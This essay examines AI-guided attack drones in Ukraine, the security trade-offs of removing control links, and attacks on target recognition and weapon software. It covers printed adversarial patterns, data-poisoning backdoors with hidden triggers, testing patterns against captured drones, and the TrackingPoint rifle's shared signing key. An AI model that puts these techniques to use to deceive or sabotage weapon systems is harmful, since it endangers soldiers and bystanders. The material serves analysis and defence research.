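The other answer is to let software finish the attack. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, uses the simplest form of this. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, the operator picks a target on the video and locks on to it. The software then follows a patch of strong contrast from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

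A drone like this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target. But the software cannot identify what it is following. If the lock slips from a tank to a passing van while the link is down, neither the software nor the crew can correct the mistake.

Most battlefield AI has been limited in this way. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. This may be changing, as Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control, and that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that a human always choose.

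### The V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres on batteries. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets autonomously, in a statement quoted by Hubina (2025) in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Its computer is built around a Jetson Orin, a commercial module from the American company Nvidia. To navigate, the drone compares its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, according to UNITED24 Media. RUSI analysts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* add that a low-flying drone with a laser rangefinder can also match the rise and fall of the ground to a map.

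Early V2U drones still had a control link. UNITED24 Media reports that an operator could take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card, and CSIS says that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile network. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. If the Ukrainian examinations are right, nobody could have steered these later drones in flight.

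The lack of a modem does not show that the software chose the targets, or chose them well, because a drone without one could simply fly to a set point and dive. The evidence for target selection is the onboard computer, the recognition software that analysts reportedly found on it, and the drones' behaviour. CSIS describes seven V2Us that left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled it and attacked together. CSIS takes this as proof of autonomous selection and group decisions, but the incident predates the versions without modems, so an operator could have directed the attack.

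CSIS is more cautious about how the drones coordinate. It suggests that they recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says it cannot confirm this inference. Its account of the recognition software is hard to follow. It names the software as YOLOv5, a neural network that assigns each object it detects to a category, yet says that the drone recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". Calibre Defence rightly makes the claim of autonomy conditional on how well the models were trained.

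### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that software had guided its final attack. According to the Ukrainian account, operators sent the drone to the petrol station, and the software then picked a target there, probably a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that the drone failed to get around a neighbouring building and never reached its target.

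The deaths and the place are not in doubt. The newspaper's reporters also saw two other Russian drones that had failed to explode, and photographed an Nvidia module inside each. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin. Russia therefore did put capable computers into such drones, but a computer can be used for navigation as well as target selection.

The rest comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, lists their evidence: the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without antennas may have followed a programmed route rather than chosen its own target. Better evidence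 comes from the unencrypted data on a module, where specialists say they found pictures of the terrain and code showing which objects the system had learned to attack.

It is unclear which drone that module came from. Meduza attributes it to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider describes modules from the wreckage of other drones. The newspaper did not show wreckage of the drone used in the fatal attack. The Insider quotes Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, as calling the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she says this is true only if the findings are confirmed, which fits the evidence better.

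If the Ukrainian account is correct, the drone was an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, though its software had little left to select. Amy McAuliffe, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that its targeting was less autonomous than the V2U's because people had chosen the petrol station. Given that choice, even a perfect recognition system would have sent the drone into a propane tank there.

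### Is a weapon without a link more secure?

To hijack a weapon through its control link, an enemy has to send it a message that it accepts. The security argument for autonomy is that a weapon with no receiver accepts no messages after launch, so an enemy can't hijack it this way. The enemy also has no video to intercept, no link to jam, and no crew transmitter to locate. CSIS concludes that electronic warfare is largely ineffective against the control of the later V2Us because there is "no signal to jam".

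Onboard autonomy can protect a weapon from hijacking through its control link, but hijacking has played little part in the cases cited to support this. Militants in Iraq only watched open Predator video, and the problem in Ukraine is jamming. Armies there have moved to onboard guidance mainly so that their drones can reach their targets despite the jamming. Encryption and checks on the sender already make it hard to forge a command. The evidence that onboard autonomy improves reliability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it protects against hijackers.

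The main reply is that a crew without a link cannot correct anything else that goes wrong. Scharre made this point about hacked weapons, and it applies equally to decoys, corrupted mission data and ordinary mistakes. Let *a* be the chance that an enemy hijacks the weapon through its link, *b* the chance that it goes wrong in some other way, and *r* the chance that a crew with a link notices the other failure and stops the attack. If all failures do equal harm and the crew can't stop a hijacker, the chance of a harmful failure is roughly

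with a link: *a* + *b*(1 − *r*)

without a link: *b*

Removing the link makes the weapon safer only if *a* is greater than *br*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 1%. If the crew would stop half of the other failures (*r* = 0.5), the weapon with a link fails harmfully on 0.6% of missions and the one without on 1%. If jamming is so heavy that the crew would stop only one in twenty (*r* = 0.05), the weapon with a link fails harmfully on 1.05% of missions, and removing the link is slightly safer. Whether to remove the link therefore depends on whether crews can see and intervene on a jammed front. A crew that trusts the machine without question also has a low *r*, even with a perfect link.

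For small drones, being able to call off an attack matters more than being able to patch the software. Nobody is likely to write a patch during a 60-kilometre flight, but the crew may well notice in that time that a bus has stopped beside the target. If a weapon waits for days, being unable to patch it also becomes a serious problem. Even between missions, technicians would have to connect individually to each weapon that has no radio.

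Designers could also limit the link to a receiver that accepts only an authenticated order to abort. The drone would need no transmitter, and an enemy who managed to forge the order could cancel the mission but not control the warhead. Jamming could still block the order, so the crew could not rely on it, but they would have some chance of recalling the drone.

McAuliffe writes that Russian officials define human control largely as the ability to alter or deactivate a system, or to limit what it can attack. The crew of a V2U without a modem can't alter or deactivate it after launch, so the only control left is the limits they set beforehand.

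The choice of link changes the enemy's options as follows:

| | Radio link | Fibre-optic cable | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the video | Possible if unencrypted | Needs access to the cable or control station | No video to watch |
| Jamming the commands | Possible | Ineffective | No commands to jam |
| Forging commands in flight | Possible if authentication fails | Needs access to the cable or control station | No receiver to accept them |
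| Corrupting software or mission data before launch | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| False satellite signals | Crew may notice on the video | Crew may notice on the video | Only onboard checks can detect them |
| Decoys and disguised objects | Must fool whoever picks the target | Must fool whoever picks the target | Need only fool the software |
| Recall by the crew | While the radio works | While the cable holds | Impossible |

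Autonomy makes deception more attractive because the defender needs to fool only the software, and captured drones can show how to do it. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, stresses that the recognition code in the Russian wreckage was readable. Encrypting the code would help only partly, because the drone has to decrypt it without a person present. The drone must therefore carry the key or have some other way of obtaining it, and an enemy who finds the drone intact can search for either.

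People in Zaporizhzhia are trying to exploit the drones' dependence on their cameras. The Slovenian news site 24ur reports in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* that they hang plastic sheeting at an angle over gas tanks so that the software will not recognise the shape. It is not known whether this works. If it does, Russian crews would have to retrain the software and load it into later drones, because they can't redirect one already in the air.

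## Deceiving target recognition: painted patterns and poisoned training data

Plastic sheeting over a gas tank hides its shape from both people and software. But recognition models also make mistakes that people don't, and an enemy can search for these systematically. Adversarial examples, such as a pattern printed on a vehicle, exploit these mistakes, while data poisoning creates them in advance by corrupting the training data.

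### How a small change misleads a model

A recognition model receives an image as a list of numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and calculates a score for each class of object. In training, software adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce its error, measured by a quantity called the loss. An attacker runs the same procedure in the other direction, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image to increase the loss:

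max<sub>*δ*</sub> *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the image, *δ* the change, *f* the model, *y* the correct answer, *L* the loss and *ε* the largest change the attacker allows.

Tiny changes can work because they add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 150,000 colour values between 0 and 1 by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, then adds the results to get a score. Changing every value by 0.01 would be barely visible. If the attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, the score moves by 1.5 (150,000 × 0.01 × 0.001). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.004. Real networks are more complicated, but this is why a model that copes well with random noise can still fail against noise chosen by an attacker.

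An enemy on the ground usually can't alter pixels inside the drone, so the pattern has to be in the scene. A printed pattern, or patch, covers only part of the picture, though it can change that part as much as the ink allows. It also has to keep working as the drone moves. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern *p* that lowers the model's confidence on average over many simulated views:

min<sub>*p*</sub> E<sub>*t*</sub>[*s*(*t*(*x*, *p*))]

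where *t* is a view with a random angle, distance and brightness, E<sub>*t*</sub> is the average over such views, and *s* is the model's confidence that a vehicle is present. Researchers usually add penalties for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring dots.

Distance removes much of a pattern's detail. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) gives the example of a two-metre pattern of 256 by 256 dots. When each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of roof, it blends about seven dots in each direction, so finer detail never reaches the model.

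### Printed patterns seen from the air

The strongest evidence that such patterns work outdoors comes from Australia. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had trained to find cars from above. They had complete access to the model. One of their patterns, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, went on the car's roof, and the other consisted of three strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a side street from a building at a height of 40 metres and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They then measured how far the patterns reduced the model's "objectness" score, its confidence that an object is present:

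| Pattern and place | Random pattern, simulated | Optimised pattern, simulated | Optimised pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Ground strips, side street | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

The ranges cover different cars, lighting and movement. The paper's text gives 85% as the largest reduction in the field, but the highest result it lists is 80%. Simulated and field reductions also use slightly different formulas, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, on the side street, the roof pattern lost little or no effectiveness in the field, while the ground strips lost a lot, although they had done better than the roof pattern there in simulation. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest this is because a roof pattern moves with the car, whereas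 strips depend on exact placement.

A lower score does not always hide the car. If the detector reports anything that scores above 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 has to lose 44% of its score to go unreported, and a 25% reduction would usually leave it detectable. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who had designed each pattern using images of the place where they later tested it. In the field they compared patterned cars with bare cars, so some of the effect may come from covering the roof with anything.

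That effect can be large. In Woo and Lee's simulations, a standard measure of detection accuracy fell from 56% to 20% when a random pattern covered the roof, and to 6% with an optimised one. The random pattern alone produced 72% of the drop seen with the optimised pattern. Woo and Lee's physical results repeat those of Du and colleagues and are not a second field test, but Shrestha and colleagues cite the paper as independent evidence of a gap between simulation and reality.

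*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the clearest failure of adversarial patterns, in a test in the Californian desert. The researchers fixed patterns 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and placed others along its route. A drone filmed the Jeep in 22 sequences, mostly from about 120 metres. In simulation, the larger patterns had reduced detection accuracy from 0.45 to 0.00 on one set of overhead images and from 0.71 to 0.02 on another. In the desert, the researchers could not find a single frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

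They suspect that scale was the main reason. In one simulated test, shrinking a pattern to 89.5% of its size removed its effect entirely. The mismatch in the field was far greater. One pattern was equivalent to a square 48 metres across in the satellite images used to design it, but it was printed about 40 times smaller in each direction. Only one pattern had been designed to allow for changes of scale, and only between half and double size. The same patterns did produce false detections in close-up phone photographs, so the printing had not ruined them. The experiment shows that a carelessly scaled pattern fails, but it is much weaker evidence about an attacker who designs one for a known drone at a known height.

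Shrestha and colleagues tested scale and angle more systematically, in simulation. To isolate the effect of the pattern itself, they compared its success rate with that of an ordinary decal of the same size. Against four detectors, which draw boxes around objects, the patterns beat the decal by at most 2.6 percentage points. They worked better against some segmentation models, which label each pixel as vehicle or background.

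Against the segmentation model they examined most closely, the pattern succeeded in 69% of cases when viewed from almost directly above at 19 to 30 metres. From 50 to 63 metres it succeeded in under 4%. The success rate also fell as the view moved away from vertical, from 29% within ten degrees to zero beyond 60 degrees. A diving drone gets closer, which makes the pattern more likely to work, but if the drone approaches at a shallow angle, its camera barely captures the roof.

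In a small physical test, the researchers put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, 21 of which corresponded to heights within the simulated range. The decal did not hide the vehicle from the detector in any of those 21 pairs. If the true success rate were 12.1%, the simulated rate they use for comparison, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. But the photographs came from only seven camera positions, and seven independent attempts would all fail about 41% of the time. As the researchers acknowledge, the result is compatible with either a steep drop from simulation or no drop at all.

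*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports better results with camouflage on plastic model vehicles 18 centimetres long. In one of its two physical tests, every camouflaged vehicle either went undetected or scored below the detection threshold. But the researchers had too few images to calculate a reliable precision figure, and testing on such small models avoids most of the problems of weather and distance.

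### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker can poison a model during development by corrupting its training data. The simplest method is to mislabel images at random, but this lowers overall accuracy, so ordinary tests may reveal it. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. The attacker adds training images that contain a particular mark and gives them a false label. The model still learns to recognise ordinary objects correctly, but it also learns to apply the false label whenever the mark appears.

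Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg measured the effect in *BadNets* (2017), using a detector for American traffic signs. They poisoned its training data with images of stop signs that bore a small sticker and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The model did about as well as a normal one on clean images, but it classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Retraining the model for another task did not reliably remove the sticker's effect, which still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

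A test on 10,000 ordinary images would not reveal a trigger if none of them contained the mark that activates it, so good test results are weak evidence that a model has no trigger. The attacker can also choose the mark, and could make it large and simple enough for the model to recognize from a distance and in poor light. An attacker can't freely choose the shape of an adversarial pattern, because it has to exploit whatever weaknesses the finished model has.

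The poisoner's difficulty is getting access early enough to alter the training data or supply a model that already contains the trigger. The second route matters because developers rarely train a model from scratch. Du and colleagues, Hartnett and colleagues, and Woo and Lee all started with models already trained on a public collection of everyday photographs, then retrained them on overhead images. A weapon developer who does the same has to trust whoever produced the original model. Checking where data and models came from, and recording any changes, would protect against poisoning better than more accuracy tests.

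### Training against attacks and comparing sensors

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against altered images. At each step, software generates changes that fool the current model and then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E[ max<sub>*δ*</sub> *L*(*f<sub>θ</sub>*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

where *θ* stands for the weights and E is the average over the training images. The inner part is the attacker's problem from before, so every training step requires an attack, which makes the method expensive. It also protects best against the kinds of change that the developers included. A model that has learned to resist faint noise over the whole picture may still fail when a bold pattern covers a roof. Woo and Lee recommend training with patterns both on and around vehicles, but they did not test this.

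Developers can easily overestimate such a defence by testing it with a weak attack. Shrestha and colleagues' first attack on a model called Swin-T succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, about the same as an ordinary decal. After they fixed a fault in their optimisation method, the success rate rose to 5.9%. The first result could have been mistaken for evidence that Swin-T's design made it immune.

Another defence is to require two different sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, since a pattern of coloured ink that fools an ordinary camera may not fool a thermal camera or a radar. How much this helps depends on whether the enemy wants to make something else look like a tank or to hide a real one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy has a 20% chance of fooling each of two sensors, independently of the other. If the weapon attacks only when both report a tank, a false tank draws an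 attack 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but a real tank escapes 36% of the time, because fooling either sensor is enough (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If one report is enough to attack, a false tank draws an attack 36% of the time and a real tank escapes 4% of the time.

Requiring the two sensors to agree therefore protects bystanders but leads to more missed targets. As with satellite and inertial navigation, the calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. A heated decoy with the right shape could deceive both a normal and a thermal camera. A commander who wants more hits also has a reason to relax the rule.

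Software can also look for the pattern itself. Woo and Lee suggest searching vehicle surfaces for abnormal patches and checking whether detections stay consistent between video frames. Shrestha and colleagues warn that some such defences look for sharp detail, and that patterns designed to be printed and seen from a distance have less of it. Neither team tested a defence.

### What a certificate of robustness covers

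A cleverer attack might still defeat any of these defences. Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee that no change within a limited set can alter the model's output for a given image. It resembles the formal verification of ordinary code, but the guarantee applies to only one image at a time.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain such a guarantee by adding noise. Software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them and reports the most common answer. This combined procedure is the smoothed model. Its answer cannot change as long as the alteration to the image is smaller than

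*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p<sub>A</sub>*) − Φ⁻¹(*p<sub>B</sub>*))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *R* is the certified radius. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.
- *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value.
- *p<sub>A</sub>* is the probability that the original model gives the most common answer for a noisy copy.
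- *p<sub>B</sub>* is the probability that it gives the second most common answer.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

An alteration of size *d* shifts the cloud of noisy copies by *d*/*σ* standard deviations. In the worst case, the leading answer moves down the bell curve by that amount and the runner-up moves up by the same amount. They meet halfway, when *d* = *R*.

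Take *σ* = 0.5, *p<sub>A</sub>* = 0.99 and *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. Now suppose that an enemy adds a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels. It contains 7,500 values (50 × 50 × 3), and if each changes by 0.5, the size of the alteration is

√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

That is about 37 times the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover the patch. It would cover changes of 0.5 each in at most five colour values, fewer than two pixels' worth. The patch might still fail to fool the model, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

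Adjusting the settings does not close this gap. To certify the patch with the same probabilities, *σ* would have to be about 18.6. Colour values only run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would bury the image and the model could no longer give one answer 99% of the time. Raising the probabilities would not help much either, because software has to estimate them from a limited number of noisy copies, which is why *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the guarantees as probabilistic. Even if 100,000 copies all produced the same answer, the radius for *σ* = 0.5 would be only about 1.9 at 99.9% confidence. A drone's computer processing 100 images per second would need about 17 minutes to get through them.

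Cohen and colleagues' results show that even small radii are hard to certify. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, they certified correct answers for 49% of images against alterations smaller than 0.5. Changing a single colour value by 0.5 is enough to reach that limit. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how combining smoothing with adversarial training gives larger radii, and how other kinds of noise can certify regions of a different shape. Shrestha and colleagues mention certified defences designed for patches but did not test any.

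A certificate is also limited because it establishes that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently classifies a bus as a tank, smoothing can certify that mistake as easily as a correct answer. It can also certify a mistake caused by a hidden trigger, because the model's response to the trigger may be very stable.

### GARD and SABER

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded two programmes on these attacks. It announced one of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. The programme aimed to explain in theory why models are vulnerable, develop defences against broad categories of attack and test those defences in realistic scenarios.

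GARD's researchers published four resources:

- Armory is a test platform for repeating the same attacks against different defences.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library for attacking and defending models. DARPA (2021) says that it also covers poisoning and attempts to extract a model.
- APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well physical patches work against detectors.
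- A Google Research collection contains sample defences that represent common approaches.

Attackers and defenders can both use ART, and Hartnett and colleagues used it to create their desert patterns. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art" defences and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. The transfer shows that the tools were usable, but not that any fielded weapon resists attack.

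The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on finding weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model. SABER is meant to create a red team that attacks existing autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft under battlefield conditions, in a series of exercises over 24 months. It focuses on systems that forces could deploy within one to three years.

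DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3,888,370 contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). BidPulsar lists another for Lockheed Martin, worth $4,699,075. The software company Kitware says it leads SABER's work on physical attacks under a $4 million contract. DARPA has published the programme's aims, its call for proposals and answers to bidders' questions, but apparently no test results. Those may take some time, since BAE's contract runs until 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026).

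### Could an enemy use these attacks in war?

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial patterns do not pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems. They base this partly on the desert test and partly on the other methods available to an enemy, who can hide a vehicle with ordinary camouflage or draw fire with a decoy. Neither method requires access to the model, and both can also deceive people. A brightly coloured pattern might hide a truck from software but make it easier for a human drone pilot to spot.

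DARPA's *SABER* states that data poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. The lack of demonstrations is weak evidence that these systems are safe, because few people have had both the permission and the equipment to try such attacks.

Much of the disagreement is about the attacker's access to the model. Du and colleagues assumed complete access, arguing that a target may use an open-source detector or that an attacker may reverse-engineer one. Both are plausible in Ukraine, because the V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, which is publicly available, and specialists reported finding readable code in Russian wreckage. The public version would not contain the weights that Russian developers trained themselves, but a captured drone might.

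Even if encryption kept the weights secret, an enemy with a working drone could show its camera different patterns and observe the response. Some researchers have designed patches for aerial detectors in this "black-box" way. A captured drone would also let the enemy test patterns through the real camera at realistic heights, which Hartnett's team could not do with a weapon. A pattern that fools the captured drone could also fool the rest of the fleet until the developers retrain the model.

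An enemy without the right drone has to rely on transfer, which is when a pattern designed for one model also fools another. Shrestha and colleagues measured this for Swin-T and a second segmentation model, ConvNeXt-T. After subtracting the effect of an ordinary decal, they found that the pattern designed for ConvNeXt-T succeeded against that model in 15.2% of cases, and the Swin-T pattern in 6.0%. Against Swin-T, its own pattern succeeded in 5.6% of cases and the ConvNeXt-T pattern in 3.2%. Patterns designed for the other model therefore had roughly two-fifths to three-fifths of the effect, though these figures come from one run per model. Du and colleagues report from earlier work that patterns transfer poorly between some detectors and well between others. Patterns should transfer more easily between successive versions of the same model, so a captured drone may remain useful to the enemy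 after an update.

An enemy does not need a high success rate if patterns are cheap. A decal that saves one vehicle in twenty may be worth printing, provided that it doesn't attract human attention or make soldiers neglect better camouflage. The defender of a city has a similar incentive to try anything that might confuse an incoming drone. The weapon's owner faces a further risk, because a drone that fails to recognize a vehicle could attack something else if it is programmed to keep searching.

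The field evidence for making a weapon strike the wrong target is much weaker than the evidence for hiding the right one. Du and colleagues tried only to keep cars from being detected. Hartnett and colleagues' patterns created false detections in simulation, but none from the air. To make a bus look like a tank, an enemy would also have to get the pattern onto the bus. The enemy could avoid that step with a hidden trigger if the triggering mark were already common on civilian vehicles, but would first have to corrupt the training data or the model.

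## Two attacks on weapon software: a self-aiming rifle and a verified helicopter

An enemy who can rewrite a weapon's software doesn't need to fool its sensors. Outsiders seldom get to try this on military equipment, but researchers have published detailed results for two systems they were free to attack. One is a rifle whose computer controls when it fires, and the other is an unmanned helicopter with critical software that engineers rebuilt using mathematical proofs. Neither is an autonomous weapon, since a shooter picks the rifle's target and the helicopter flew test routes without selecting targets.

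### The TrackingPoint rifle

The American company TrackingPoint fitted an ordinary bolt-action rifle with a computerised scope and sold it for about $13,000, according to Fortune (2015). The shooter places the crosshairs on a target and presses a button to tag it. Software then tracks the target and works out where the bullet will go, given the wind, the temperature and the ammunition. The shooter holds down the trigger, but a lock prevents the shot until the barrel lines up with the tagged spot. Runa Sandvik, a security researcher who had never used a gun before, did not miss once with the rifle.

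Sandvik and her husband, Michael Auger, bought a rifle and worked on it on and off for about a year. At first they made little progress. *When IoT Attacks* (Sandvik and Auger, 2015) credits the maker with several sound precautions: the scope disabled its USB ports at start-up, rejected implausible settings from the phone app and accepted only signed and encrypted updates. Its Wi-Fi password was easy to guess and owners could not change it, but an attacker who joined the network gained few useful powers.

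The researchers got further only after they took the scope apart and copied its stored files, which damaged the rifle. Sandvik (2016), in *10 Things I Learned From Hacking A Linux-Powered Rifle*, explains that the files exposed commands that the phone app never used. The scope accepted these commands without checking who had sent them or whether the values made sense. In one demonstration, the researchers entered an absurdly high bullet weight. The crosshairs jumped to the right, but the display showed no warning, and a shot at a target 50 yards (46 metres) away hit a different target to its left.

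They could also lock the trigger or disable the scope. According to Guns & Ammo, they said they could program the rifle to malfunction at a chosen time or place.

The worst flaw was that every TrackingPoint rifle contained the same secret key, and the scope accepted updates signed with it. Opening one rifle therefore gave the researchers the means to permanently change all the others. Scharre warns about this kind of shared flaw in fleets of weapons. The researchers would still have had to reach each rifle by Wi-Fi, which was off by default, as Popular Science's *Smart Rifle's Software Can Be Hacked To Shoot Off-Target* notes.

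### What the manual trigger prevented

Sandvik and Auger could not fire the rifle remotely, because a person has to pull the trigger. TrackingPoint's founder, John McHale, stressed this. IBTimes' *Hacked TrackingPoint Sniper Rifle Aims Away From Target* quotes him saying that the shooter remains responsible for pointing the gun in a safe direction, and that "the fundamentals of shooting don't change even if the gun is hacked".

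He was right that a hacker could not make an unattended rifle shoot someone, but his argument is weaker when someone is holding the rifle. A three-foot miss at 50 yards is an error of just over one degree, which a shooter is unlikely to notice by looking at the barrel. The scope is also meant to let shooters rely on the computer to calculate where the bullet will go.

The trigger mechanism limited the harm because the software could block a shot but not cause one. An autonomous weapon lacks this protection because its software must be able to fire. Its designers could still use hardware to enforce other limits, such as a separate timer that disarms the warhead after an hour whatever the main computer does.

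By Sandvik's account, TrackingPoint responded poorly. She and Auger wrote to the company when they proposed their conference talk, but heard nothing until a Wired reporter contacted the company a week before the event. The two researchers then explained each flaw and how to repair it. McHale said he was glad of the research and planned to work with them, and the company promised to mail customers a USB stick with a patch. A year later, Sandvik said the patch had never arrived. The company had instead told customers on its website that they could keep using Wi-Fi if they were confident there were no hackers within 100 feet.

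### DARPA's helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) assumed that attackers would know everything about a vehicle's design and source code. Researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter. Boeing then applied them to its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 metres long that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team of professional testers attacked the original software, then attacked the rebuilt version after each of three 18-month phases.

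The main accounts come from people who ran or built the project. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, managed it for DARPA, and Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, rebuilt the aircraft software. They describe the tests as follows:

| Software | Red team's access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original, both aircraft | Documents and source code, for six weeks | Took over the quadcopter in flight and compromised the helicopter within an hour |
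| Phase 1, quadcopter | The same, for six weeks, with wireless attacks only | Did not break in |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | The same, plus full control of the onboard camera's software, for six weeks | Destroyed the camera program but could not disrupt flight |
| Phase 3, helicopter | Malicious software in the camera and on a USB device | Could not make the helicopter leave its permitted zone |

The second phase was the hardest test because the engineers gave the red team administrator rights over the Linux system that ran the camera, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. The team could then run any program it liked from inside the aircraft.

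In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious software attacked it from the camera and a USB stick. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by the developers of its operating-system kernel, reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety. The safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

Some descriptions overstate these results. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, quotes a project member as saying they had proofs that their systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited". The red team was more careful in its final report, calling the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and reporting no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed. Cofer and colleagues likewise claim only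 that the testers found no exploitable flaws in the rebuilt portions.

In August 2021 DARPA let outsiders try to hack the quadcopter at the DEF CON hacker conference. Its defences held "comprehensively", according to Gernot Heiser (2021). Heiser helped to develop those defences, and in his brief announcement he does not say how many attackers there were or how long they had.

### Proving that the camera cannot write to flight-control memory

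Each aircraft had a flight computer, which kept it in the air, and a mission computer, which handled the camera, the radio and the flight plan. The camera program ran on the mission computer alongside the control program, which passed commands to the flight computer. An enemy who took over the camera could therefore try to overwrite the control program's memory and issue commands through that program.

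The mission computer ran seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating-system core with full control of the processor. Other programs can use only the memory the kernel assigns them. The camera program could write to the control program's memory only by getting the kernel to do the writing or to give it access.

Testing cannot rule this out. If a request to the kernel consisted of four 32-bit numbers, there would be 2<sup>128</sup> possible requests, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. A request might also be harmless in one state of the system and harmful in another.

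Formal verification covers all these cases with a general argument, much as algebra can show that the sum of two even numbers is always even without trying every pair. The engineers first write a policy, *P*, that lists which program may write to which part of memory. The property they need, called integrity, is that for every step the camera program causes, from a state *s* to a state *s*′, and for every memory location *x*,

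if *s*′(*x*) ≠ *s*(*x*), then (camera, *x*) ∈ *P*

The camera program can change a memory location only if the policy allows it. The policy does not list any location in the control program's memory for the camera, so nothing the camera program does can change that memory.

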